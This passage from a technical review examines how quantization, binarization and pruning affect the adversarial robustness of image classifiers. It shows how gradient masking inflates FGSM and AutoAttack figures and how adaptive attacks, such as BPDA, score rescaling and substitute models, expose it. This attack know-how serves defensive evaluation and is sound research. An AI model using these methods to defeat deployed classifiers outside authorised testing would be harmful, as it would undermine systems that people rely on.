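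FGSM is still useful for some purposes. Low accuracy under FGSM is conclusive evidence that a defence is weak, and the attack needs only one backward pass. FGSM can also help rank adversarially trained networks during development, provided that a stronger attack has confirmed that their gradients are sound. With a random start, it quickly produces images for adversarial training. It is also useful for transfer attacks, because Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step adversarial examples transfer between networks better than iterative ones. Running it alongside PGD adds little computation and provides the first of the five checks.

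### MeanSparse and the limits of AutoAttack

Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness when a network contains flat operations. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operator that engineers can add to an adversarially trained network without retraining it. Before each activation function, the operator takes the average μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over the training set, and replaces any value within ασ of the average with the average itself:

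output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, otherwise a

For example, with an average of 0.40 and a band of 0.02 on either side, every value from 0.38 to 0.42 becomes 0.40. This is meant to block small variations that an attacker could exploit while leaving larger ones alone. But the operator is flat inside the band, like a rounding step, so gradients cannot pass through values there.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, none of them written for this operator. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks for cases like this, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy found so far beside the AutoAttack figure. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with and without MeanSparse:

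| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| With MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appeared to add 2.11 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. When AutoAttack's own versions of PGD were combined with BPDA, which lets gradients through the operator's flat band, the modified network's accuracy fell to 42.25%, 0.41 points below the original network's. Both accuracies are still upper bounds, so such a small difference does not prove that MeanSparse did harm, but the apparent gain has disappeared.

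## Quantization: storing numbers with fewer bits

Rounding activations creates flat bands as a side effect, while MeanSparse adds them on purpose, so high FGSM accuracy in a network with rounded activations deserves the same suspicion. Rounding the weights doesn't create flat bands, but some networks with rounded weights also mask their gradients, for a different reason.

### Rounding weights and rounding activations

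A b-bit number can take 2ᵇ values, so a quantizer needs at most 2ᵇ levels and moves every value to the nearest one. Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, writes the usual version, with evenly spaced levels, as

x̂ = s · (clip(round(x/s) + z, q_min, q_max) − z)

Here s is the distance between levels, z is the integer that represents zero, and q_min and q_max are the smallest and largest integers available. The quantizer divides x by s, rounds the result, adds z and clips the sum to the range from q_min to q_max. The device stores that integer. Subtracting z from it and multiplying the result by s gives an approximation of x.

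Weight quantization rounds the weights once, before the network runs. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.7 and a 4-bit quantizer uses the integers from −7 to 7, with z = 0. The step s is then 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The layer still multiplies its input by a fixed number, so a change of 0.05 in the input shifts the product by 0.015 instead of 0.017. Rounding the weights therefore does not remove the input change, and gradients pass through the layer as before.

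Activations depend on the image, so the network has to round them each time it runs. In the networks that Lin and colleagues studied, each block applies a convolution, rescales the result, passes it through ReLU6 and then rounds it. ReLU6 turns negative values into 0 and values above 6 into 6, so the values to be rounded always lie between 0 and 6. With 3 bits, there are eight levels in this range, spaced 6/7 ≈ 0.857 apart. The lowest three are 0, 0.857 and 1.714, and the rounding boundary between 0.857 and 1.714 is 1.286.

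If an attack moves an activation from 1.20 to 1.25, both values round to 0.857 and the change disappears. If it moves the activation from 1.20 to 1.35, the rounded value jumps from 0.857 to 1.714, so rounding makes the change nearly six times as large, from 0.15 to 0.857. With 8 bits the step is only about 0.024, and the same two changes become 0.047 and 0.141. Rounding to 8 bits therefore has little effect on changes of this size.

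Clean accuracy is a poor measure of how much rounding has changed a network. If rounding the weights shifts every class score by at most η, the correct class's score may fall by η while the next-highest score rises by η. A correct prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay correct only if the gap between the two scores was more than 2η. Kiselev rounded the weights of a small residual network for CIFAR-10 to 6 bits, which lowered accuracy by 0.29 percentage points. The rounding changed 5.3% of the predicted labels on held-out images, and 24.5% of those on images close to a decision boundary. Attacks push images towards decision boundaries, so weight rounding could plausibly change FGSM accuracy by a few points in either direction without making the network more or less robust overall.

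### Noise that grows from layer to layer

Lin and colleagues measured how rounding activations affects a 28-layer Wide ResNet, using CIFAR-10 and FGSM with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. They computed the attack with the straight-through estimator so that the rounding did not block the gradient. The last two columns of the table give results for networks trained with their defence, which adds a penalty to the loss.

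| Activation bits | Clean, ordinary | FGSM, ordinary | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Ordinary 5-bit rounding lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points and FGSM accuracy by 9.1 points. In VGG-16, a plainer convolutional network, FGSM accuracy fell by 25.3 points at 5 bits. Measuring only clean accuracy would have missed both drops in FGSM accuracy.

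This is the opposite of what one might expect from a filter for small perturbations. To find out why, Lin and colleagues compared the activations A of a clean image with the activations A′ of its attacked version, using the relative distance

D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

The distance D was computed after the first convolutional layer for 128 test images, with and without 3-bit rounding, at attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Rounding reduced D at small budgets and increased it at budgets above about 3/255.

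The reduction in D at small budgets is possible only if most activations lie well away from a rounding boundary. If activations were spread evenly between the levels, rounding would leave the average size of a small shift unchanged but raise its average square, which determines the Euclidean distance. A shift of 0.05 would cross a boundary about 6% of the time and become 0.857, raising the mean square from 0.0025 to about 0.043. ReLU6 makes it plausible that most activations are far from a boundary, because it leaves many at or near zero, and these have to rise to about 0.43 before they round up to the next level. Weak noise would rarely push them that far, and stronger noise would do so more often.

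An attack of 8/255 is small compared with the image, but in quantized VGG-16 networks, D grew from one convolutional layer to the next, and faster with fewer bits. Lin and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. By the deeper layers, the perturbation is large enough to push many activations across a rounding boundary, and each crossing changes the next layer's input by a full quantization step.

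The explanation is reasonable, and attacks computed on a separate VGG-16 showed the same downward trend. But the drop from 39.3% to 30.2% only measures lost accuracy against a single gradient step. The full-precision Wide ResNet had only 1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so it had almost no robustness to lose at that budget.

### The Lipschitz penalty

Lin and colleagues' remedy, Defensive Quantization, tries to stop the noise from growing, so that rounding works on small perturbations throughout the network. It limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest k for which

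‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. In other words, k is the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 can stretch a perturbation by a factor of up to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, while ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot stretch it at all.

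For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant under Euclidean distance is the largest singular value of W. Computing singular values throughout training would take too long, so Lin and colleagues add a cheaper term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, multiplying by W preserves the length of every vector. For a layer with a single weight w, the penalised quantity is (w² − 1)², which is 0 at w = 1, about 1.56 at w = 1.5 and about 0.56 at w = 0.5, so the penalty discourages both shrinking and stretching. In a residual network, each block adds its input to its output. This can double a difference even if neither branch stretches it, so Lin and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average.

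With β = 0.001, the 5-bit network reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 51.8% FGSM accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's FGSM accuracy from 39.3% to 49.1%. Rounding added another 0.7 to 2.7 points, depending on the number of bits. With β = 0.0003, four of the five quantized networks had lower FGSM accuracy than the full-precision one.

A network that never stretched a perturbation would have a robustness guarantee that held against every attack of a given size. Changing each pixel value of a CIFAR image by up to 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, so the gap between two class scores could change by at most √2 × 1.74 ≈ 2.46. Any image whose correct class led by more than 2.46 would keep its label. But the penalty only encourages a Lipschitz constant of 1, and rounding would break the guarantee anyway, because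 a tiny change can push a value across a rounding boundary and become a full step. The network's robustness therefore has to be measured with strong attacks.

Lin and colleagues ran ten-step PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, the same budget as every attack in the table. They used the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002 for the defended networks. The transferred attacks come from a separately trained VGG-16.

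| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, transferred | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 63% | 64% |
| Ordinary, with defence | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 59% | 50% |
| FGSM with random start | 91.6% | 52% | 43% | 89% | 91% |
| FGSM with random start, with defence | 94.0% | 63% | 50% | 91% | 92% |
| PGD | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% | 83% |
| PGD, with defence | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

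For the ordinarily trained network, the defence raised FGSM accuracy by 14 points and PGD accuracy by 3. The defended network classified more than half of the FGSM images correctly, but PGD, which took ten smaller steps within the same budget, caused it to misclassify 96% of the test set. FGSM accuracy alone therefore overstates its robustness. At 2/255 the defence raised PGD accuracy from 56% to 62%, but PGD took only two steps there. The gap between the attacks was smaller on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the defence raised accuracy at 8/255 from 42% to 45% under FGSM and from 5% to 10% under PGD.

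Lin and colleagues argue that their defence does not mask gradients. They used the straight-through estimator, and they write that robustness to transferred attacks improved consistently. In their own results, however, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network became less robust to these attacks, with accuracy falling from 63% to 59% under transferred FGSM and from 64% to 50% under transferred PGD. Even so, the results don't look like masking, because white-box PGD reduced accuracy far more than transferred PGD, as it should when gradients are usable. The simplest reading is that the penalty made a single gradient step much less effective and ten steps only slightly less effective.

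The defence worked better when Lin and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD attack rose from 43% to 50% with random-start FGSM training and from 44% to 50% with PGD training, and clean accuracy rose in both cases. These gains are more credible because they hold under an iterative attack on networks that already had some robustness. However, the comparison does not show how much of the gain the penalty would produce without rounding.

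### Masking from rounded activations

An earlier defence also combined activation rounding with PGD training, but used tanh instead of ReLU6. Rakin and colleagues reported in 2018 that it greatly improved robustness. Lin and colleagues reproduced the defence with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, following Mądry and colleagues' setup, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The transferred attacks came from a PGD-trained VGG-16.

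| Activations | Clean | PGD, white-box | PGD, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network appeared to gain more than 20 points under the white-box attack, but it was less accurate than the full-precision network under transferred attacks. It was also less accurate under transferred attacks than under the white-box attack, which is a warning sign of masking. Lin and colleagues attribute this to tanh, because the ReLU6 network had equally coarse rounding and showed no such sign. The derivative of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.07 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about units whose inputs are far from 0, even when a large enough change to the image could still change their outputs. The straight-through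 estimator doesn't fix this because it only corrects the gradient of the rounding step.

The attack in this example was PGD, so iterative attacks do not always expose masking in quantized networks. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) used a wider range of attacks and separated the effects of rounding weights and rounding activations. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 1 to 4 bits. Clean accuracy was 89% at full precision, 88% with only the weights rounded, and 79% with both weights and activations reduced to 1 bit.

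| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights | 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 18% | 19% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 8% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 0% | 83% |

BIM is an iterative version of FGSM without a random start. SPSA and ZOO estimate a direction from the network's outputs instead of using its gradients. The first three attacks changed each pixel value by up to about 0.03, close to 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack and ZOO search for the smallest successful change in Euclidean distance.

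Rounding only the weights made almost no difference. Reducing both weights and activations to 1 bit raised accuracy to 66% under both FGSM and BIM, but SPSA, which does not use the network's gradients, reduced it to 16%. An attack with less information should not do better, so most of the apparent robustness came from bad gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which computes gradients with the straight-through estimator but uses a different loss, reduced accuracy to 11%. Its successful changes had an average Euclidean length of 0.78, compared with 0.58 at full precision. This could mean that the network was slightly harder to fool, or only that the attack had more trouble finding the smallest change.

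Attacks without gradients, such as ZOO, can also fail. ZOO estimates the slope by changing one pixel value by a small amount h in each direction and dividing the difference in the results by 2h. Suppose h is 0.0001 and a nearby activation is rounded to the nearest third. Usually both changes leave the activation on the same level, and the estimated slope is 0. Occasionally they put it on either side of a boundary, and the estimate is (1/3)/0.0002 ≈ 1,667. Neither estimate helps much in finding a harmful change. SPSA works better, probably because its way of estimating the slope suits noisy functions, as Bernhard and colleagues suggest.

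The study also helps explain why FGSM experiments disagree about whether quantization helps. With 4-bit weights and activations, Bernhard and colleagues' network had 18% accuracy under FGSM, and Lin and colleagues' ordinary 4-bit network had 19%. But their full-precision accuracies were 12% and 39%, so the first study recorded a small gain and the second a large loss. Under iterative attacks, both full-precision networks had single-digit accuracy.

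### Binarized networks

Binarization, the most extreme form of quantization, restricts each weight, and sometimes each activation, to −1 or 1. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa claimed in 2017 that binarized networks resist some attacks better than ordinary networks do. Bernhard and colleagues objected that the evidence came only from MNIST and from networks with randomized rounding, which makes gradients noisy.

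*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) tested binarized networks without the randomness, and they still looked robust. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with binarized weights had 93.18% clean accuracy and 26.98% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, while the full-precision version had 94.46% and 0.00%. The binarized network still had 17.91% accuracy when the attack was repeated from 20 random starting points.

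Two checks suggested gradient masking. Adding PGD steps did not strengthen the attack, and attacks transferred from a full-precision network lowered accuracy more than white-box attacks did. A third check, raising the perturbation budget, showed nothing unusual, so a tester who ran only that check would have missed the masking. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the weight-binarized ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.41%.

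Gupta and Ajanthan traced the failure to the way signals pass through trained binary weights. The gradient at the pixels is the product of an error signal, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, and the Jacobian J, which records how each class score responds to each pixel value. If the scores are very far apart, the error signal vanishes, as it does in a distilled network. The remedy is again to rescale the scores, this time by multiplying them all by a positive number β before applying softmax. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the Lipschitz penalty.) The predictions stay the same, but the gradient becomes

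(p(β) − y) · β · J

where p(β) holds the new probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A very large β makes the first factor vanish, and a β close to zero makes the second one vanish, so the attacker needs a value in between.

One of their two methods starts with the β that makes the average singular value of J equal to 1, then reduces it if necessary to keep the probability of the correct class at least ρ below 1. For d classes, this is certain to hold if

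β < −ln(ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ))) / γ

where γ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With ten classes and their choice of ρ = 0.01, the numerator is about 6.8. If the scores span 150, as in the distillation example, β must be below about 0.045. The other method searches for the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image. The table gives results for this second method. All the attacks have a random start, and the maximum-norm budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for CIFAR-100.

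| Dataset and network | FGSM | FGSM, scaled | PGD | PGD, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, full precision | 7.62% | 5.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, binarized weights | 40.49% | 2.51% | 26.98% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, binarized weights and activations | 40.84% | 19.09% | 8.57% | 0.04% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, binarized weights and activations | 79.92% | 15.39% | 78.01% | 0.02% |
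| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, binarized weights | 25.22% | 1.80% | 8.23% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16, binarized weights | 19.82% | 1.76% | 17.44% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, binarized weights | 37.76% | 14.17% | 25.71% | 2.73% |

FGSM seemed to lower the fully binarized VGG-16's accuracy by only about 10 points from 89.69%, and PGD gave nearly the same result. Scaling the scores reduced accuracy under attack to 0.02%. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so enlarging the gradient would not by itself strengthen the attack. Gupta and Ajanthan infer that scaling turns some entries that were exactly zero into usable ones.

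Parts of AutoAttack would have estimated robustness more accurately than plain PGD here, though still not correctly. The fully binarized ResNet-18 kept 6.32% accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD with a non-saturating loss and 21.45% under the Square Attack.

Gupta and Ajanthan's results seem to conflict with those of Bernhard and colleagues, who saw no extra robustness from 1-bit weights. The last layer probably explains the difference, because Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer, whereas Bernhard and colleagues kept the first layer and the last dense layer at full precision. If the last layer adds up hundreds of activations with weights of −1 or 1, its scores can easily lie far apart. The ImageNet experiments fit this explanation. Networks for ImageNet perform poorly when every layer is binary, so designers usually leave the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling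 factors elsewhere. Gupta and Ajanthan report, without giving figures, that such networks showed no masking and that ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely.

Binarization seems to reduce robustness when the starting network has real robustness. Gupta and Ajanthan also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD at 8/255. Under the strongest attack tried on each network, accuracy was 47.17% at full precision and between 39.34% and 42.14% for three kinds of weight binarization. Accuracy under PGD without scaling was within about 2 points of these figures, so masking was a minor problem in these adversarially trained networks.

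### From 2 bits on ImageNet to 8 bits on microcontrollers

More recent tests cover more widely used number formats. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) compares ResNet-34 networks for ImageNet at several bit-widths under FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and other attacks. The 2-bit and 4-bit networks were more accurate than the 32-bit one at small budgets, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the budget grew. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network, where rounding reduced weak noise and enlarged strong noise. However, *Breaking the Limits* links the advantage at small budgets to disrupted gradients, so the advantage is not proof that rounding filters the attack. The low-bit networks had no comparable advantage against adversarial patches, which alter one region of an image heavily instead of every pixel slightly.

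Rounding to 8 or 16 bits is too fine to filter much, but accuracy under FGSM can still rise at these bit-widths. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with both weights and activations at bit-widths from 1 to 16. It used FGSM with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and a Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a change with a small Euclidean norm. The FGSM figures are shares of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they are slightly higher than ordinary attacked accuracies.

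| Bits | FGSM accuracy | Average length of Carlini–Wagner changes (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 11.9% | 0.111 |
| 1 | 13.7% | 0.822 |
| 2 | 20.6% | 0.360 |
| 4 | 29.2% | 0.249 |
| 8 | 29.9% | 0.155 |
| 16 | 36.7% | 0.112 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack left at most 0.1% accuracy at every bit-width. The two columns rank the quantized networks in opposite orders. The 16-bit network is the most robust by FGSM accuracy, but the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it with changes as small as those that fooled the full-precision network. A 16-bit number has 65,536 levels, so rounding can hardly explain a gain of 25 points. The quantization method, DoReFa-Net, also clips activations to the range from 0 to 1 at every bit-width, and gradients vanish outside that range. Clipping is therefore a more likely cause of the gain than rounding, though the experiment did not separate their effects.

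The paper concludes that quantization gives some protection, because the attack needed larger changes at low bit-widths. For the 1-bit network, the changes had an average ℓ2 length of 0.822, above the budget of 0.5 that CIFAR-10 tests commonly allow. But the attack ran for only 25 steps at a time, and it had to make the wrong class win by 5 points of raw score, which is harder in some networks than in others because their scores differ in scale. A better attack might have succeeded with smaller changes.

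Small devices commonly run 8-bit networks, and an attacker there often sees only the predicted label. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) started from a 2024 study by Costa and Pinto, which tested 8-bit and 32-bit versions of a small ResNet for CIFAR-10. In that study, 8-bit rounding looked like an excellent defence. Under a maximum-norm Square Attack with changes of about 0.01, the 8-bit version had 82.3% accuracy and the 32-bit version 6.1%. Under ZOO, the figures were 87.5% and 24.7%.

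Huckelberry and colleagues avoided the rounding by training a full-precision substitute on 50,000 images labelled by the target network. The substitute agreed with the target on about 83% of images. They computed attacks on the substitute, with a maximum-norm limit of 8/255, and applied them to the target. Accuracy was 50.0% for the 8-bit version and 51.1% for the 32-bit version under FGSM, and 38.0% and 40.2% under PGD.

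The paper describes the method as exploiting weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, but it worked about equally well on both versions. With 1,000 test images, the sampling error is about 3 points either way, so differences of 1.1 and 2.2 points could easily be chance. The 8-bit network therefore probably did much better under the Square Attack and ZOO because its rounded outputs made the search harder. That difficulty does not protect against an attacker who can train a substitute model.

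## Pruning: removing weights and filters

Pruning removes terms from a network's computation without rounding those that remain, so gradients still reach the pixels and gradient masking is less of a concern than in coarsely quantized networks. FGSM accuracy can still mislead, because most pruning studies start from ordinarily trained networks, whose robustness FGSM overstates even before pruning.

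### What to remove, and what to do afterwards

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, on the assumption that they contribute least to the output. Filter pruning removes whole filters, which are blocks of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input to produce one output channel each. A layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in 64 input channels, has 64 × 576 = 36,864 weights. Removing half the filters leaves 18,432, and the next layer also loses the weights it applied to the missing channels.

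Engineers must also choose whether to rank within each layer or across the whole network, and whether to prune in one step or in rounds (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021, *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*). Merkle and colleagues removed half the remaining weights in each round and trained the network to convergence between rounds, so six rounds left one weight in 64. Pruning is usually followed by fine-tuning, which is further training, normally on clean images only, that lets the remaining weights make up for the missing ones. Methods that prune or fine-tune with an adversarial loss are a form of adversarial training and raise separate questions.

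### A classifier with six weights

Suppose a linear classifier has weights 0.9, 0.5 and four of 0.1. Their absolute values add up to 1.8, so a maximum-norm attack can shift the score by up to 1.8ε. The smallest ε that flips the decision is therefore the score divided by 1.8. Removing the four small weights lowers the sum to 1.4. In the table, the two inputs with large weights are both 1.

| Value of the four other inputs | Score before pruning | Smallest ε before | Score after pruning | Smallest ε after |
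|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.78 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.22 | 1.4 | 1 |

When the four inputs are 0, their weights add nothing to the score but still add 0.4ε to the attack, so pruning them helps. Pruning the same weights hurts when the inputs are 2, because they then add 0.8 to the score and still only 0.4ε to the attack. In general, pruning makes the decision harder to flip if the removed weights contributed less to the score, per unit of absolute weight, than the weights that remain. Magnitude pruning doesn't account for this because it ranks weights by size alone.

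The effect of pruning also depends on which norm limits the attack. Under a Euclidean limit, the smallest change that flips the decision has length score/√(Σwᵢ²). The four small weights make up 22% of the sum of absolute weights, but removing them lowers the Euclidean norm by less than 2%, from 1.049 to 1.030. With all inputs at 1, pruning therefore shortens the necessary change from 1.72 to 1.36, although the smallest maximum-norm ε stays at 1.

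### Pruning individual weights

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, proved a general version of this contrast. Take a linear classifier with the same clean accuracy t on two equally common classes. Its FGSM accuracy is at most

(t/2) · Σ wᵢdᵢ / (ε · Σ|wᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the difference between the two classes' average values of input i, over correctly classified images. The average Euclidean distance from an image to the decision boundary, counting misclassified images as zero, is exactly

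(t/2) · Σ wᵢdᵢ / √(Σwᵢ²)

Pruning small weights shrinks Σ|wᵢ| much more than √(Σwᵢ²). If Σwᵢdᵢ does not fall much, pruning raises the limit on FGSM accuracy and barely changes the Euclidean distance. A higher limit does not guarantee higher accuracy, but Guo and colleagues' tests on MNIST agreed with the theory. They repeatedly removed a third of the remaining weights from linear classifiers and retrained them. At a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, sparser classifiers tended to have higher FGSM accuracy, which for a linear classifier is also worst-case accuracy. The Euclidean distance stayed level or fell slightly. For classifiers that told 1s from 7s, it fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round.

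For deep networks, the theory uses the Lipschitz constant L of the gap g between the correct class's score and another class's. No input change smaller than g/L can close that gap. Guo and colleagues proved that randomly removing a larger share of the weights in any layer lowers an upper bound on the expected L.

The theorem provides only weak support for pruning. It leaves out the effect of pruning on the gap g, and the proof sketch derives the fall in L from the chance that pruning cuts off every unit in the last hidden layer. In LeNet-300-100, a small network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, each unit in the last hidden layer has 300 inputs. At a compression rate of 90%, the chance that random pruning removes all the inputs of even a single given unit is 0.9³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The guaranteed benefit is therefore negligible at ordinary compression rates, and the case for pruning depends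 on the experiments.

Those experiments covered two LeNets on MNIST, and a VGG-style network (93.01% clean accuracy) and a ResNet-32 (92.89%) on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues pruned ten copies of each network in rounds and attacked them with FGSM, FGSM with a random start, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly linearises the network to find an adversarial change with a small Euclidean norm. Unlike the linear classifiers, the deep networks became more robust by both kinds of measure as sparsity rose to a threshold, then became less robust.

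The rise in Euclidean distance under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner makes this better evidence than FGSM accuracy alone, but Guo and colleagues ran no multi-step maximum-norm attack. They also report that, on some images, DeepFool made little progress against the ResNets after its first iteration, which may mean the attack got stuck.

They also tested heavily pruned LeNets from an earlier project that two of them had worked on, again on MNIST with an FGSM budget of 0.1.

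| Network | Weights removed | FGSM accuracy | Average DeepFool distance (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | None | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.21% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.07% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Pruning LeNet-300-100 raised its accuracy under FGSM by nearly 12 points, but reduced the average change DeepFool needed to make it misclassify an image by a fifth. Both results could be correct, since the six-weight classifier shows that pruning can affect robustness under the two norms differently. FGSM may also have missed harmful changes, and only a stronger maximum-norm attack could show whether it did. Pruning made LeNet-5 less robust by both measures.

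### Pruning filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, made the stronger claim that pruning could serve as a defence by itself. They removed filters, layers or both from networks trained on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned the pruned networks on clean images for 200 epochs. They removed 10% of ResNet56's filters. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The FGSM attack used a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 and gradients from the pruned network.

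| Network | Removed | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | Filters | +0.60 | +3.68 |
| ResNet56 | Layers | +0.84 | +3.20 |
| ResNet56 | Both | −0.60 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.37 | +0.64 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layers | +0.15 | +1.44 |
| MobileNetV2 | Both | +0.17 | +1.05 |
| VGG16 | Filters | +0.89 | −2.21 |

The largest gain was ResNet56's, from 21.60% to 25.28%. How Jordao and Pedrini ranked the filters made little difference, since five different criteria raised accuracy under FGSM by 3.00 to 4.29 points. They attribute the gains to lower capacity and less overfitting, and note that the deeper networks benefited more on average.

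Other results in the paper make that explanation doubtful. Jordao and Pedrini removed filters one at a time, without fine-tuning. Removing a filter raised FGSM accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy for only about 8% of the filters, but the share rose to about 80% when they accepted a loss of up to one point in clean accuracy. Removing one filter barely reduces a network's capacity. More likely, the FGSM accuracy of an ordinary network shifts easily when anything disturbs the network.

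The length of retraining had a similarly large effect. A pruned ResNet56 gained 3.64 points of accuracy under FGSM attack when trained from scratch for as many epochs as the original, but 1.64 points when trained for twice as long. This two-point difference is more than half the headline gain.

Jordao and Pedrini used no iterative attack. In their other CIFAR-10 tests, they covered the centre of the image with a black square or applied changes such as blur. Their ImageNet test used a set of common corruptions, on which filter pruning raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.14 points. None of these changes were optimised to cause errors, as an attack would be. The paper also reports higher accuracy when the attack is generated using the unpruned network, but such an attack is usually weaker.

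### How concentrated weights can help an attacker

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about structured compression in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. A network is more compressible when a few units or filters hold most of a layer's weight, because removing the others then has little effect. They argue that the same concentration gives an attacker a few very sensitive directions to exploit.

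The table below shows three ways to arrange the weights in a layer of four units that all receive the same four inputs. The layer's total weight, measured by the Frobenius norm √(Σw²), is 2 in each arrangement. The last column gives the most that any one unit can shift if an attacker changes each input by up to 0.03.

| Arrangement | Largest sum of absolute weights in a unit | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
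| All sixteen weights are 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 |
| One unit has four weights of 1, the others have none | 4 | 0.12 |
| One unit has a single weight of 2, the others have none | 2 | 0.06 |

Concentrating the weight in one unit doubles the largest shift. Concentrating it further, in a single weight, cancels the increase. Barsbey and colleagues proved a general bound with the same two effects. If k of a layer's h units hold all the weight in equal shares, and each has r nonzero weights, then

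largest sum ≤ (√(hr)/k) · Frobenius norm

Structured sparsity (fewer active units) raises this bound, while unstructured sparsity (fewer weights per unit) lowers it. A similar bound applies to layers dominated by a few singular values, so it is relevant to low-rank factorization.

A large shift in one unit does harm only if later layers pass it on. The full theorem multiplies the bounds for successive layers and adds a correction for how well their most sensitive directions line up. For a network with two classes, the result is

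average attacked loss ≤ average clean loss + ε · K · Σ|cᵢ|

where K is the combined bound for the hidden layers and the cᵢ are the weights of the final layer. An upper bound on the loss cannot prove that a network is vulnerable. Barsbey and colleagues therefore checked the Euclidean version on a small MNIST network whose layers they made more or less compressible. The bound was about ten times too high, but it rose and fell with the real increase in loss (a correlation of 0.947).

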